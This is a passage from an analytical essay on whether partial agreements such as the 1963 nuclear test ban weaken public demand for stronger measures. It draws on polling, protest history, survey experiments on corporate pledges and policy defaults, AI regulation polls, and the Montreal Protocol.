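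The full ban is still not legally in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear facilities, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China. Senate Republicans blocked American ratification in the 1990s. Russia ratified the ban in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Almost all other countries support it, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country ratified recently.

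The halt to testing has lasted anyway, though it now looks less secure. The last declared nuclear test was North Korea's in September 2017. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. The American charge against China concerns a very small explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says that the monitoring data are inconclusive and that no state is openly violating the treaty. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives. NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of nuclear warheads, says the blast was meant to improve the detection of small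 nuclear tests.

The dispute over Lop Nur is a smaller version of the one in 1963. Instruments can now detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, but they cannot always identify a very small one. The 1996 treaty provides for short-notice inspections to settle such cases, but only once it is in force. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organization, reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising these inspections in Namibia in November 2026. In the interview, Floyd says he is troubled that some states are willing to consider a return to testing.

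### "An arms-control disaster"

Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, allowed that the 1963 treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster" in a 1975 article quoted by Boyer, "The Charade of Piecemeal Arms Limitation". The figures support the contrast, since fallout fell sharply while weapons development continued. A researcher at SIPRI went further, borrowing John Stuart Mill's line that a small remedy for a great evil produces no result at all. That is too harsh a judgement on the nuclear treaties as a whole, because the drop in fallout was a considerable result.

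In 1976 Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament specialist, criticized the superpowers for having "institutionalized" their competition by negotiating rules for it. She was writing about SALT, but the point also applies to testing. The Chiefs' safeguards guaranteed the laboratories a role, and the 1974 treaty limited the size of both sides' explosions. By then underground tests were routine, violated no agreement, and seldom made news.

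The usual reply is that no better treaty was available, and for July 1963 this is convincing. Kimball and Boese regard a full ban as out of reach from the first meeting with Khrushchev. The treaty could be a "disaster" only if it was worse than the realistic alternative, which was more testing in the open air. The Chiefs wanted that testing as well as the underground tests they got.

The reply is weaker for the years that followed. Seismology kept improving, which made verification easier, yet in 1974 the superpowers chose a high limit over a full ban. By then the main obstacle was that both wanted to keep testing. That wish had been at least as strong before the 1963 treaty, but the treaty made it easier to act on, because a government could now develop new warheads with little fallout. If atmospheric tests had continued, a president might eventually have found it easier to stop testing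 than to defend it. This is the most plausible form of Feld's complaint, and it depends on whether the public would have stayed angry for another ten years.

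## Polls and protest groups after the test ban

American anger about nuclear weapons faded quickly after tests moved underground. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* documents the change and offers the strongest evidence for the safety-valve reading. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list. Magazines ran far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963, and novelists and film-makers largely turned to other subjects. The Student Peace Union, which had once attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in spring 1964.

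Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that peace movements had flourished a year earlier, but that the "frantic search for solutions did not last long". This was more than a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam, so the war cannot have caused the change. But Rabinowitch attributed it only partly to the test ban. He also cited the end of the Cuban conflict and vague signs of better relations with Moscow, which could explain the change even if the test ban had no effect.

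Even I. F. Stone, who in 1970 blamed the test ban for draining support from the disarmament campaign, shared the relief in September 1963, when he wrote, "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again."

### What the polls measured

The fall from 64% to 16% is less certain than it looks, because the two figures may answer different questions. Boyer cites a book about Americans' hopes and fears for one and a collection of Gallup polls for the other. The hopes-and-fears surveys began in 1959 and let people describe in their own words what worried them about the nation's future. Worries about war and peace dominated the answers for decades, according to the Pew Research Center's *The Optimism Gap Grows* (1997). Gallup's usual question asked for the most important problem facing the country today. War is a natural answer to the hopes-and-fears question even in a calm year, and 1959 was fairly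 calm. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that in August 1959 only 19% of Americans expected a world war within five years.

Gallup's own question gives a less dramatic starting point. In November 1962, just after the missile crisis, about 24% of answers concerned the threat of war or the Cold War in general, and another 31% concerned Cuba. The fall to 16% was steep if worry about Cuba counts as fear of war but modest if it doesn't, and it began from an unusually tense month.

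Several questions that pollsters asked repeatedly give a better view of the months around the treaty:

| Gallup question | Before the signing | After the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a world war within five years | 53% (September 1961), 24% (April 1963) | 34% (June 1965) |
| Think a peaceful settlement with Russia is possible | 61% (December 1962), 48% (June 1963) | 44% (August 1963), 47% (early March 1964) |
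| Approve of Kennedy as president | 61% (July 1963) | 62% (August 1963), 56% (September 1963) |
| Foreign affairs as a share of "most important problem" answers | 61% (December 1962) | 28% (March 1964), 20% (June 1964) |

The polls show little sign of the "euphoria" that the Joint Chiefs feared and some journalists reported. Fear of war had fallen by more than half before the treaty was signed, and it had risen again by June 1965. Hopes of a settlement with Moscow were slightly lower two weeks after the signing than in June 1963, though the change was barely larger than sampling error. Kennedy's approval rating, which had jumped 13 points after the missile crisis, hardly moved in August 1963.

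Attention to foreign affairs collapsed too early for Vietnam to explain it. In April 1964 only 36% of Americans told Gallup they had given any attention to events in South Vietnam. But about half of the drop between December 1962 and March 1964 came from people no longer mentioning Cuba, and by September 1963 only 3% still named Cuba as the top problem. Smith gives no overall figure for foreign affairs between December 1962 and March 1964, so the rest of the drop may have come before the treaty, after it, or both.

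Public opinion seems to have changed much less than public attention. Nehnevajsa (1966), in *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context*, drew on surveys since 1950 and found that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans had always supported civil defence measures such as fallout shelters. The 1963 treaty had "no profound effects" on these attitudes. The study was for the government's civil defence office, which would have welcomed this finding. But if people had believed the treaty had removed the danger, they would presumably have lost interest in shelters. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, likewise found in more than 500 surveys that attitudes to arms control were fairly stable, while public attention came in short bursts.

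Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, even though 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. They also imagined nuclear war mainly in abstract terms, which is consistent with Osgood's point about remote dangers. This evidence fits the explanation that the test ban removed a visible harm better than it fits Edelman's theory of false reassurance. Most Americans kept roughly the same views, and the active minority lost its most persuasive issue.

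The surviving polls can't show how much of this was due to the treaty. Two surveys several years apart show that the public mood changed, but a missile crisis, a thaw, a treaty and the start of a war all came between 1959 and 1965. A good test would have been to ask the same people the same questions in June and October 1963, including what they thought the treaty did and whether they still wanted a full test ban.

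### Five explanations for the quiet

Boyer began by setting aside two popular explanations. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both forces had been at work throughout the 1950s, when protest was growing, so neither can explain a sudden decline. The article then proposes five causes that were more specific to the period, and they depend on the test ban to very different degrees:

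| Explanation | When it took hold | Dependence on the test ban |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of reduced risk | After the missile crisis, and again with each treaty | Partial |
| Loss of immediacy, as weapons and tests went out of sight | Autumn 1963 | Strong |
| Enthusiasm for the "peaceful atom" of nuclear power | Mid-1960s | None |
| Deterrence theory, which made large arsenals seem safe | Late 1960s | None |
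| Vietnam and the New Left | Autumn 1963 among some students, 1965 among the public | Slight |

If the treaty had a direct effect, it was most likely to make the nuclear danger feel less immediate. It ended the atmospheric tests that had kept nuclear weapons in the news, and with less news there were fewer films and programmes to remind people of the danger. In 1967 the psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed that missiles waiting in their silos "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". The treaty was not the only cause, because the government was also playing down civil defence and memories of Hiroshima were fading.

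People had better reason to feel safer than critics of the treaty allowed. The number of weapons was rising, but the risk of nuclear war also depends on how likely governments are to use them, and that had probably fallen since October 1962. The treaty was partly a result of this improvement. Americans had started to relax by April 1963, before the treaty was signed, so it can't account for all of their relief.

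Nuclear power and deterrence theory came too late to explain the collapse in public interest in 1963 and 1964. President Eisenhower started his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, but power plant construction gained momentum only in the mid-1960s. Robert McNamara's best-known public explanation of deterrence, in which each side is safe because it could destroy the other after being attacked, dates from 1967. Both might help to explain why interest took so long to recover.

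### Students, SANE and Women Strike for Peace

The American protest movement was already changing before the treaty. Prominent peace campaigners had founded its most important organization, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), in 1957. SANE relied on newspaper advertisements, famous sponsors and access to politicians. When a senator accused it of harbouring communists in 1960, its board responded by barring them from membership. Several directors resigned, the student branch broke away, and many students came to prefer marches to advertisements. In February 1962 about 5,000 students demonstrated for disarmament in Washington.

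Many of these students moved on to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main organization of the radical New Left. Soon after the test ban announcement, SDS issued a manifesto, *America and the New Era*. The manifesto cited the treaty as evidence that the Kennedy administration deeply wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be relied on to do so. SDS therefore expected to focus on American intervention in poorer countries. This is unusually direct evidence for the safety-valve reading, because the activists themselves gave the treaty as a reason to work on something else.

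SDS also had other reasons to leave the nuclear issue. Its leaders admired the civil rights movement and disliked SANE's cautious style. When they sent organizers into poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. Many in SDS would probably have moved on even without a treaty, though perhaps not so soon.

Activists also turned their attention to Vietnam well before most voters did. At the University of Wisconsin, a student group founded to oppose nuclear testing dropped the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organize a rally against growing American involvement in Vietnam. This weakens the argument that any decline before 1965 must be due to the treaty. That argument may hold for the general public, but protest groups depend on the few people who follow foreign affairs closely.

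After 1965, Vietnam clearly displaced nuclear weapons as a public concern and as a priority for protest groups. In February 1965, according to PBS, a Gallup poll found that 29% of Americans named Vietnam as a problem facing the nation and 26% named civil rights. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and non-proliferation shared item 9 on a long agenda, and the other items all concerned Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed to give the war priority until it ended. SANE split the next year over how closely to work with the radicals, and in 1969 it dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. When Gallup asked that year for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% of people mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

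Women Strike for Peace should have been the group most vulnerable to the safety-valve effect, because fallout was its central concern. It began with a one-day strike on 1 November 1961. The organizers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part, but the group's own historian could not verify the number. Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, describes how members campaigned under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" and took their children to a hearing of the congressional committee investigating them. Ending tests was its most urgent goal, and the group celebrated the treaty with a march at the United Nations in November 1963.

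But Women Strike for Peace didn't disband after its victory. Vietnam became its main concern, and some of its leaders continued to press for a full test ban. The Student Peace Union did collapse, although its members had been less focused on radioactive fallout in milk. Many campaigners evidently still had plenty of energy after the treaty, and they soon turned to opposing the war.

The treaty's separate effect on American protest therefore probably lasted only about 18 months, from the autumn of 1963 to the spring of 1965. After that, the Vietnam War would have drawn away most of the activists anyway. A stronger movement in those months could have done little for Johnson's proposed missile freeze, which Moscow opposed. It might have had more influence on underground testing, because the decision to slow down was largely Washington's.

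### Half a million marchers in 1964

Protest in other countries, by contrast, grew. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), estimates that 200,000 people joined 44 antinuclear Easter marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962. By 1964 half a million people were marching in 20 countries. The average per country rose from about 15,000 to 25,000, so the addition of new countries probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

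The marches should have been shrinking by then if the treaty had reassured everyone who worried about nuclear weapons. It ended American, British and Soviet fallout for people everywhere, and few people outside the United States had to worry about being sent to Vietnam. The difference may be due to what the marchers wanted. British campaigners had long demanded that Britain give up its own bomb, which the test ban did not require. American groups had concentrated on testing, so the treaty gave them much more of what they wanted.

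The foreign marches did not last either. Within a few years the campaign had almost vanished, and protest over Vietnam overshadowed it in Britain, as in the United States. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, attributes the decline to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, the belief that the treaty and détente had ended the nuclear crisis, and the pull of Vietnam and other causes. These explanations are all plausible, but they do not establish which factor came first in each country. Growth in some countries could also have offset a fall in others in the 1964 total.

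In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023), Wittner accepts that public pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major concern, but still calls the treaty a turning point because it showed that arms control was feasible.

### Did officials want to calm the public?

Some officials hoped to satisfy public opinion, though the safety-valve reading doesn't require anyone to have planned the effect. In 1957 President Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the political losses from more tests would outweigh the slight military gains. In an official analysis, the administration warned that *On the Beach*, a 1959 film in which radiation kills the last survivors of a nuclear war, might lead audiences to think of "radical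 solutions" to the nuclear danger rather than the practical, safeguarded disarmament measures the government preferred.

Kennedy's conduct looks less like an attempt to quiet the movement. In November 1962 he met Norman Cousins, the co-chairman of SANE, and asked him to help convince Khrushchev that the president sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins carried messages between the two leaders and wrote part of Kennedy's American University speech. Kennedy is unlikely to have given a protest leader this role if he saw the protesters mainly as a nuisance.

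Several of Kennedy's officials later said that protest had worked. Glenn Seaborg attributed the treaty to persistent pressure from influential leaders and movements around the world, and McGeorge Bundy agreed that world opinion was the main cause. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave most of the credit for persuading the president to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. If they were right, Stone was wrong to doubt that public opinion could produce even a limited ban, and losing that pressure was a real setback. Officials were responding to public pressure, which any concession that people wanted was likely to reduce, but these accounts don't show that they signed the treaty to avoid deeper measures.

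### Missile defence and the Freeze

Americans still objected to plans to base nuclear weapons near their homes. The Pentagon first planned to put nuclear-armed missile defences near large cities, and residents of several suburbs campaigned against them. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the first sites to missile bases in thinly populated states, which removed the local grievance much as the test ban had removed the grievance over fallout. But the dispute continued in Congress, and the Senate only narrowly approved the system that August.

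Boyer is somewhat inconsistent about how much the public cared. He writes of "considerable journalistic and public attention" but later describes a debate confined mainly to specialists. Either way, the opposition helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a deeper agreement than anything the much larger protests of the early 1960s had achieved. Pressure on a few undecided senators may have mattered more than the number of protesters.

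The next mass movement appeared in the early 1980s. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign wanted both superpowers to stop testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally against the arms race in New York, and that autumn voters backed the Freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The sociologist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), attributes the movement's later decline largely to politicians who adopted weaker versions of its demands, and to President Reagan's softer language and return to arms talks. The movement declined without getting a freeze, which suggests that negotiations can relieve some public pressure before they produce a treaty.

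Reagan's government also made an offer specifically to dampen protest in Western Europe. Under the "zero option" of November 1981, the United States would cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed all of its own. Wittner reports that senior NATO officials went along with it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, but the protests kept growing, and about five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983.

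Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted the zero option. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought withdrawing the offer would be "political dynamite", and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty eliminating the missiles. Officials had intended the offer as a safety valve, but it had become a commitment they could not easily escape. The preamble to the 1963 test ban had also promised more than the governments were ready to do, but it contained no specific offer the other side could accept.

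## Experiments on whether modest measures weaken demand for strong ones

Nobody can observe what Americans would have demanded without the 1963 test ban treaty, but researchers can study a similar question on a smaller scale through experiments. If they randomly choose half of a large group to read about a modest measure, the two halves should be alike in other respects. Any difference in their support for a stronger measure is then probably due to reading about the modest one.

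The most relevant experiments concern environmental policy, where companies and governments often offer a mild remedy to people who want a strict one. These experiments test the part of the safety-valve argument that depends on domestic public opinion, but they cannot show whether one government learns to trust another.

### Company pledges and support for bans

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked whether companies can prevent strict laws by voluntarily restraining themselves a little. They surveyed activists, voters and government officials, all of whom might demand such laws. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The officials, 923 in 2015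 and another 608 in 2016, worked at all levels of government, though most were local.

Participants first said whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks or on the sale of bluefin tuna. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies had voluntarily agreed to a weaker measure, and repeated the question about the ban. The strength of the pledge and the share of companies taking part varied at random. Food companies, for example, promised containers with at least 70% recycled content or only 30%, and either all or half of the companies in the industry joined.

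Some of the shallow pledges required very little. The strict rule for cars would have required every new model to get at least 60 miles per gallon. The shallow pledge was for 40, close to the average that American rules had already set for 2020.

The appendix by Malhotra and colleagues gives the effects separately for the first, second and third issue that each person considered. Averaged over the three, support for the strict rule changed by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

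| Group | All companies, deep pledge | All companies, shallow pledge | Half the companies, deep pledge | Half the companies, shallow pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Officials (2015) | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

Pledges by a whole industry clearly reduced support for regulation, even among activists, while pledges by half of it had almost no effect. The voter sample showed the same difference, but voters hardly distinguished between deep and shallow pledges.

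Part of this response is reasonable. A ban eliminates jobs or raises prices, as respondents were told, and it achieves less if companies have already reduced the harm. But then people should care mainly about how much the harm falls. If all tuna companies are the same size, having all of them avoid 20% of the waters where bluefin live protects about as many fish as having half of them avoid 40%. Yet across the six issues, the smaller pledge by all companies reduced the Audubon affiliates' support by 14 points, while the larger pledge by half of them reduced it by 3. People may have thought that a pledge by everyone was fairer or more likely to last, which would be a sensible reason to prefer it. The voters' indifference to how much the companies had promised is harder to defend.

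In the 2016 survey of officials, support for regulation, averaged over four issues, fell by about 3 points when half the companies joined, 8 points when 95% joined and 13 points when all of them did. Going from 95% to full participation therefore reduced support by about 5 points, as much as going from 50% to 95%.

These shifts could change political outcomes, because a law with a narrow majority can fail if it loses a few supporters. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which the supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% after a shallow pledge by the whole industry and to 4% after a deep one. The simulations depend on assumptions about how opinions turn into policy, so these figures are much less certain than the survey results.

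In 2018 the team repeated the experiment on two of the issues with about 4,000 people, to check whether people had changed their answers only because they were asked the same question twice. The researchers skipped the first question for a random half of them, and the results were nearly the same. The order of the pledges mattered a little more. Audubon affiliates who considered the half-industry pledge first reduced their support for a law by 3 to 6 points, while those who had already considered a pledge by the whole industry hardly reacted to it. So half measures looked worse after a whole-industry pledge, but they were weak substitutes for a law in either order.

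The importance of participation creates a problem for arms control campaigners, who usually want as many countries as possible to join a treaty. Wide membership makes a modest treaty more effective, but it may also make it a more convincing substitute for a stricter one.

### A green-energy default and a carbon tax

Three American behavioural scientists ran six closely related experiments in 2017 and 2018, this time on two government policies. The modest one was a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without forcing them. Under it, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out. The strong one was a tax of 40 dollars per ton of carbon emissions.

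Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could choose only between the tax and nothing, while others could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers varied which policy participants decided on first and added a second pair of policies, a default retirement savings plan and an expansion of Social Security (the American public pension system) paid for by higher contributions.

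| Strong policy and circumstances | Support without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs emphasized | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs emphasized, new sample | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, alongside the unrelated retirement default | 44% | 44% |
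| Carbon tax, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security expansion, order varied | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy school graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security expansion, policy school graduates | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in all nine comparisons with a related default. Four of the drops were not statistically significant on their own, but the consistency across all nine is hard to dismiss. The retirement default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once.

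The experiments that varied the order are closest to the situation after August 1963, because some participants had already decided on the modest measure when they considered the strong one. In the main sample, considering the modest measure first reduced support for both the carbon tax and the Social Security expansion from a majority to a minority. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green-energy default, which was about 86% in either order. Training in public policy did little to prevent the drop in support for the strong measures, although just over half of the graduates said their work had involved public policy.

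Support for the tax seems to have fallen because participants overestimated the default. They generally rated it as at least as effective as the tax, although it is less effective. In the final experiment, some participants learned that such defaults change the behaviour of only some households and that household electricity accounts for a small part of emissions. Support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the default without this information and 72% among those who received it. Support for the default was similar in the two groups, at 82% and 79%. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for it by about as much.

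This is good evidence for Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance. It also suggests that advocates of a modest step can counter this reassurance by admitting that the step is modest, without losing much support for it. Kennedy was similarly frank about the test ban, but voters would have had to remember his caveats for months or years, whereas participants in the experiment read the correction just before choosing.

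Even participants who knew that the tax was more effective were less likely to choose it when the default was available, so false beliefs don't fully explain the effect. The researchers suspect that people welcomed an excuse to avoid a painful policy. This motive may be weaker in arms control, since a full test ban would not have raised household heating bills. Its perceived drawback was the risk that Moscow would cheat, which worried some voters and senators much more than others.

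### When voluntary action raises support or changes nothing

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found in two studies that announcements of new voluntary corporate practices can also increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. The paper suggests that companies' action might alert people to a problem they had not thought needed regulating. It also considers the opposite prediction, that people might think companies are handling the problem and see no need for a law.

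These results may differ from those of the pledge experiments because the proposed laws were different. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring everyone to adopt a practice that a company had already chosen. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens, which might lead its customers to support a ban on cages. If a large company can do without such eggs, a ban looks practical. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the laws went far beyond the pledges, and a promise to use recycled plastic does not show that shops could manage without plastic. It also matters that McDonald's is only one company, because pledges by part of an industry did little to reduce support for a law.

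If this explanation is right, a partial treaty could have opposite effects on two later goals. The test ban might have increased support for extending the same rule to France and China, but reduced support for a ban on underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. The experiments do not establish this, but it is consistent with the order of later treaties. The NPT, which was meant to place restrictions on more countries, came decades before the full test ban.

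A Swiss experiment found hardly any effect in either direction. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 people of voting age about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts. A third read about the same efforts and then an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they do for the environment.

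People believed the accusation. They rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the first group did, and they were more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. But their support for a law to reduce the harm did not change detectably, and their support for making companies report on their efforts was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read about the voluntary measures alone.

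This result is compatible with the carbon tax experiments, in which information about a weak measure raised support for a strong one by 12 percentage points. In Switzerland, reading about the voluntary efforts had not significantly reduced demand for regulation, so there was little lost support to recover. Kolcava suggests that people already had firm opinions after long public debates. Before the experiment, 44% of participants had named one of the two problems as the most important environmental issue in Swiss politics. Modest measures may therefore weaken demand for strong ones most on subjects that people have seldom thought about.

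By that standard, nuclear testing in 1963 was closer to Swiss plastic waste than to neonicotinoid insecticides, one of the less familiar subjects in the American pledge experiments, because Americans had been arguing about fallout for almost a decade. That familiarity might help explain why attitudes to arms control stayed fairly stable while attention to it collapsed.

The Swiss averages also hide a difference between left and right. People on the left became somewhat less supportive of regulation after reading about the voluntary efforts, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of people on the left who read about neither. People on the right became, if anything, more supportive, especially after the accusation. A campaign might therefore lose some of its natural supporters after a modest measure, while a few opponents become more open to regulation. As in the coalition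 model, the result depends on how many people move each way.

### Experiments on AI rules

No published experiment appears to have tested whether pledges by AI companies, or weak AI rules, reduce support for stronger rules. The closest large study is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between two hypothetical regulatory proposals at a time, with features that varied at random. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, rely on government or on the companies themselves, and apply nationally or internationally.

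People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but they preferred government rules to self-regulation by only about 3. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People seem to have cared more about the aim of the rules than about who was in charge, so a company pledge that convincingly promised safety might satisfy many of them. The experiment cannot confirm this because it offered government rules and self-regulation as alternatives, rather than telling some participants that companies had already acted and then asking whether they still wanted a law.

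Companies might find it hard to convince people. In Verasight's June 2026 poll of American adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9% thought that the AI rules companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. The pledge experiments avoided this problem by telling people to suppose that the companies would keep their promises. But distrust does not necessarily create demand for a law. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI, which agrees with the Swiss result.

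In another poll from June 2026, support for a ban on local data centres depended on the alternative offered. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of American voters preferred a ban to building the centres without AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred an identically worded ban when the alternative included safety standards. This resembles the drop in support for the carbon tax, but it is weaker evidence for the safety-valve reading because voters could not choose both policies. The standards were also mandatory and covered extreme risks, so many of the voters who switched may have got what they wanted. A better test would be to tell people that the standards were already law and ask whether they still wanted a ban.

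### From a survey to a treaty

In the experiments on pledges, the carbon tax and greenwashing, people read a few sentences or a short article and answered within minutes. The results therefore show immediate reactions, and nobody measured whether these lasted a week. The effect could fade as people forget the measure, or it could grow if newspapers cover the issue less and campaign groups lose members, as happened after 1963.

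The researchers also measured what people said they wanted, not what they would do about it. The activists' reaction in the pledge experiments is especially interesting because protest depends on people like them. A drop of up to 20 points in their support for a ban could lead to fewer letters and smaller marches, but the researchers did not count either. Kolcava thinks organized campaigns and petitions check companies better than broad shifts in opinion do, which is another reason to study how activists act.

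Some of the samples were also unusual. Only 9% of the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues invited in 2015 completed the survey, and three-quarters of those worked in local government, so their answers are a poor guide to how a senator would react to a treaty.

The biggest difficulty is that a law and a treaty depend on trust in different ways. A government can impose a law on companies it distrusts, and distrust is one of the main reasons to do so. If companies behave well voluntarily, the law looks less necessary. A treaty needs the rival's consent and usually some confidence that the rival will comply, so good behaviour under a small agreement can make a larger one look safer. Evidence of cooperation could therefore reduce support for regulating companies but increase support for a treaty.

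A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell a random third of participants that their country and a rival had just signed a partial agreement, another third that the talks had failed, and the rest nothing. They could also tell some participants exactly what the agreement still allowed. They would then ask everyone whether they supported a stricter agreement, whether they trusted the rival, and what they thought the partial agreement did. Several months later, they could repeat the questions and invite people to sign a petition or give money to a campaign. If the partial agreement raised trust in the rival but reduced the number of signatures, the stepping-stone and safety-valve readings would both be partly right.

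## Comparison with other treaties that began small

The experiments measured reactions within minutes, but a treaty can take decades to deepen or stall. Governments took five years to move from a research agreement on the ozone layer to a planned phase-out of the main chemicals that harm it. They took 68 years to get from a ban on using chemical weapons to a ban with inspections. On climate change, they have concluded three major agreements since 1992, but their pledges still fall far short of their stated goal.

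### Ozone: from research to a phase-out in five years

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone over Antarctica.

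That discovery would probably have led to some agreement on CFCs even without the Vienna Convention. But the governments at Vienna had asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to organize talks on a protocol, so negotiations were already planned when the news came.

The result was the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Its original text (UNEP, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987) froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. For halons, related chemicals used in some fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze. Developing countries that used little of either had ten more years to comply. This was a partial agreement, since it would have let half of CFC consumption continue indefinitely.

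The protocol also required members to review these limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and to convene panels of scientists and other experts at least a year before each review. Members could then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. Such a decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notification.

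Members used this procedure at the first opportunity. In London in June 1990, they agreed to end consumption of the listed CFCs by 2000. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) cites the expert assessments as the basis for the decision, which took effect on 7 March 1991. In 1992, members moved the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

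Under the original schedule of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an industrial country could have consumed 8.25 times its 1986 amount of CFCs during the 1990s. The limits in the current version add up to 4.5 times the 1986 amount over the same decade and allow no consumption afterwards, except for uses that the members agree are essential.

The London meeting also shows how much the procedure helped. Members could not use the vote to add new chemicals to the list or create a fund for developing countries, so they did both through a separate amendment, which needed ratification, took effect in August 1992 and bound only the countries that accepted it. The same governments approved both measures at the same meeting, but the amendment took three times as long to come into force.

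Trade rules encouraged other countries to join. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, unless the non-member could show that it was obeying the limits. Staying outside therefore meant losing customers, and a company could not escape the rules by moving its factory to a country that had not signed.

Industry had its own reason to accept stricter limits. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for years, but it supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A phase-out would create a market for the new substitutes it could sell. In the pledge experiments, by contrast, companies took small steps in the hope of avoiding a law.

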